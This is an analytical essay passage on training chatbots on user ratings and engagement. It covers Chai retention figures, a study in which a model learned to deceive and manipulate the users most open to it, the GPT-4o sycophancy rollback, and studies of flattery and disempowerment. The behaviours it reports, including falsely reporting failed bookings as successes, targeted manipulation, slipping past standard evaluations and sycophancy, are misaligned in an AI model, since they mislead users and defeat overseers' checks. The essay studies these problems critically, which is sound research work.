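| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

The changes are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model. The reward model that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. Avoiding replies that people rejected raised retention twice as much and hardly lengthened conversations. If the margins are standard errors, the difference between those two retention figures is about twice its standard error, so it could still be partly due to chance.

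Conversation length also depends on things other than what the chatbot writes. When Irvine and colleagues delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter. The researchers assumed that people who talk for longer and come back are enjoying themselves, but did not test whether users approved of the extra time.

### What training can do with careless ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far a model might go to earn a thumbs-up. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained it on those with especially good or especially bad ratings, then started again.

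| Setting | Why harmful answers got good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Users wanted encouragement for something harmful, such as taking drugs | To encourage them |
| Booking a ticket | Users couldn't see that the booking had failed | To report a success, or to talk them out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | Users who took the risk enjoyed it at first | To leave out the drawbacks |
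| Political questions | Users liked agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model had gone through safety training and rarely behaved this way at first, except sometimes in the third setting, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The ticket buyers, like the searcher who believed in the 23:10 train, are satisfied only at first, until they reach the airport.

In another test, only 2% of the therapy-style users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else suitable advice. A company that read 1,000 of these conversations at random would expect only 20 to involve such users, and its average ratings would look normal. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also often failed to detect the change. Adding safety examples to the training data made little difference. Using another model to remove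 harmful conversations from the data helped more but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

These results show what training can do if some people give such ratings, but they don't show how many people do. Williams and colleagues also made the 2% easy to recognise by giving each user a background that hinted at whether they were gullible or independent. Real users may give fewer clues in a single conversation, though a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has more clues to use.

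### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder failure reached the public a few months later. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. This excessive agreement or flattery is called sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the chatbot's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

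OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It gave more detail on 2 May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including better use of the chatbot's memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

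An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs have a weight of $w$ and the main signal has the rest, the flattering answer wins when

$$0.6(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1-w) + 0.4w,$$

which is when $w$ is above about 0.29. At a weight of 0.25, training still favours the frank answer. At 0.35 it favours the flattering one, although the main signal still counts for nearly twice as much as the thumbs. OpenAI has not said what weights it used. Its account also includes no comparison of versions trained with and without the thumbs, so they are a likely cause of the sycophancy but not a proven one.

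Before the launch, the update had generally done well in OpenAI's tests on prepared questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use. These measures are close to what the new reward encouraged, so the results were likely to be good whether or not the answers had improved. Campbell and Fiske described this problem with measures that share a method. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because users had responded well.

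Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a model's launch, even if users' ratings were good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction, and planned an optional trial phase for some updates. These changes address the mistake fairly directly, because most of them add evidence beyond users' immediate reactions.

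### Do people prefer to hear that they are right?

The GPT-4o update changed too many things at once to show how much users liked the flattery itself. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly with 2,405 people in the United States.

In two experiments, participants imagined being someone whom users of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict. They then read an answer that agreed either with them or with the forum's users. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds, and the chatbot either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. The table shows the estimated effect of affirmation on ratings, which were on a scale from 1 to 7.

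| Rating | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People gave better ratings to the answers that made them less willing to apologise. In an exploratory analysis of messages that participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after the critical answers, compared with 50% after the affirming ones. A warm, human style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so a company could make its chatbot sound less gushing without fixing the problem.

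Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for praise, but a reward based on these ratings would favour affirming answers either way. The third experiment is also harder to interpret as harm, since some of the 800 people may have been in the right. The researchers measured only whether people intended to use the adviser again, minutes after the conversation. They did not ask people what they thought of the advice a week later, after seeing the other person.

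Existing chatbots often affirmed users without any special instructions. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 forum posts whose writers other forum users had judged to be wrong, and on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

### Ratings before and after people act

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing what people think of advice after they have used it. The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, studied conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that the exchange could leave someone with false beliefs, or that the person was handing over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. For example, some users asked Claude for the exact wording of every message to a romantic partner and seemed to send the messages unchanged.

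A language model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It found severe potential for users to form false beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, and severe potential for them to hand over decisions in about 1 in 6,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). The model's ratings were within one level of human raters' over 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

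To see what users thought, Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifier to over 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumb:

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential, of all three kinds | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had judged or acted against their own values | Well below average |

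According to Anthropic's summary, people view such exchanges favourably in the moment but tend to rate them poorly once they appear to have acted on them. That reading is reasonable, but the study compares different conversations and does not follow anyone over time. The signs in the last row also often included statements of regret, such as "it wasn't me" from people who had sent messages the chatbot had drafted. Someone who has just written that is unlikely to press thumbs-up, so the low ratings partly result from how the category is defined. The result still shows that some people come to regret advice of a kind that users tend to rate highly, but not how many, because most people who regret a message probably don't go back to tell the chatbot.

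The middle row is more worrying, because it suggests that asking users later may not solve the problem. Some of these users had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies against them, and had ended relationships or confronted people as a result. Most expressed no regret, because they still believed in the conspiracies. The searcher with the wrong train time finds out on Sunday night, but someone who believes the neighbours are spies may never get such clear evidence of the mistake. A survey a week later would record approval, but not the informed approval that Harsanyi had in mind.

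Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would favour disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers, had Claude write 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. Picking from more answers did not much change the share of disempowering ones, so the model neither favoured them nor selected against them. It had been trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why it did not favour these answers as users appeared to.

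### What developers say they aim for

Both companies now say that they are not trying to maximise time spent. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares more about whether people did what they came to do, which is task success, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, and said that ChatGPT should help people think through a question such as whether to leave a partner, without giving them an answer. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it sees this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

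Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, sets a different standard. Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote much of it, want Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. People return to such friends because the friendship adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person "would endorse on reflection" doing so. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve should get help with learning. This standard is very close to considered approval. Claude is also meant to consider users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic.

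If the man who walked out of the dinner comes back every evening to hear that his sister was at fault, his visits would look like usefulness by OpenAI's measure of return, but Anthropic's standard would treat them as a problem unless he would endorse them on reflection. Whether he would endorse them is much harder to measure from a log than whether he came back.

There is little evidence yet on whether practice matches these aims. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models but has not disappeared. Among rated conversations, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, which could reflect changes in the chatbot, in its users or in who gives ratings. All of these conversations took place before Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026, so they can't show whether it made a difference. OpenAI's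 statement includes no figures for how often people do what they came to do. Sharma and colleagues have published their classification prompts, so other companies could run the same analysis on their own chatbots.

### The case for listening to users

Ratings and return visits carry information about usefulness. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and results from Chai support this. Avoiding replies that users rejected brought more people back. On Chai's four-star scale, a reward model trained to avoid one-star and two-star replies lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while one trained to favor four-star replies had no clear effect (1.2%, ±2.5). Low ratings may therefore be more informative than high ones, perhaps because people press the top rating almost automatically, as 84% of Chai's ratings were four stars.

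People can also check many answers. About 40% of the Claude conversations involved software development, where users can usually see whether the code runs. Someone who keeps getting broken code will complain or leave, just as people searched less after their search engine got worse. A company that ignored its users' ratings would have to rely more on its own opinion of what is good for them, which is also risky.

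This defence is strong for tasks with quick, visible results but weaker for advice about a quarrel, where the results are slow and the user hears only one side. The difference may not show up in averages, because personal advice is a small part of all use.

To find out what ratings measure, a company could randomly give people answers that are sound or unsound, and flattering or plain, on questions where a mistake would do little harm. It would ask for a rating immediately and another a week later, once people knew how things had turned out. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

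| Answer | Rating at once, out of 100 | Rating a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and plain | 70 | 75 |
| Sound and flattering | 80 | 76 |
| Unsound and plain | 60 | 40 |
| Unsound and flattering | 74 | 41 |

On average, soundness adds 8 points to the immediate rating and flattery adds 12. A week later, soundness adds 35 points and flattery only 1. Immediate ratings would then reflect usefulness, as their defenders say, but training on them would reward flattery more, as critics say. The company could trust immediate ratings much more if flattery added almost nothing to them. Someone would still have to check answers independently when they concern beliefs that people may never find out are false.

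Studying return visits takes a longer experiment. The MIT Media Lab describes two parallel studies with OpenAI. One analyzed nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and surveyed users, and the other tested effects on users in a controlled trial. A company could combine these approaches by randomly assigning people to a more or less agreeable chatbot for several months, as in the trial of warm and cold chatbots, but letting them decide when to use it. It would then ask returning users whether the earlier advice had worked. If the agreeable version drew more visits but its advice worked no better, the extra visits would not be evidence that it was more useful.

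Some people might still prefer the agreeable version. Sharma and colleagues accept that users' ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, not just a passing reaction. The company could test this at the end by letting people choose which version to keep. If many chose the agreeable one, knowing that it usually took their side, their choice would be much better evidence of considered approval than a thumbs-up. It would not show that the advice was good for the people they had quarrelled with, whose opinions the company never hears.
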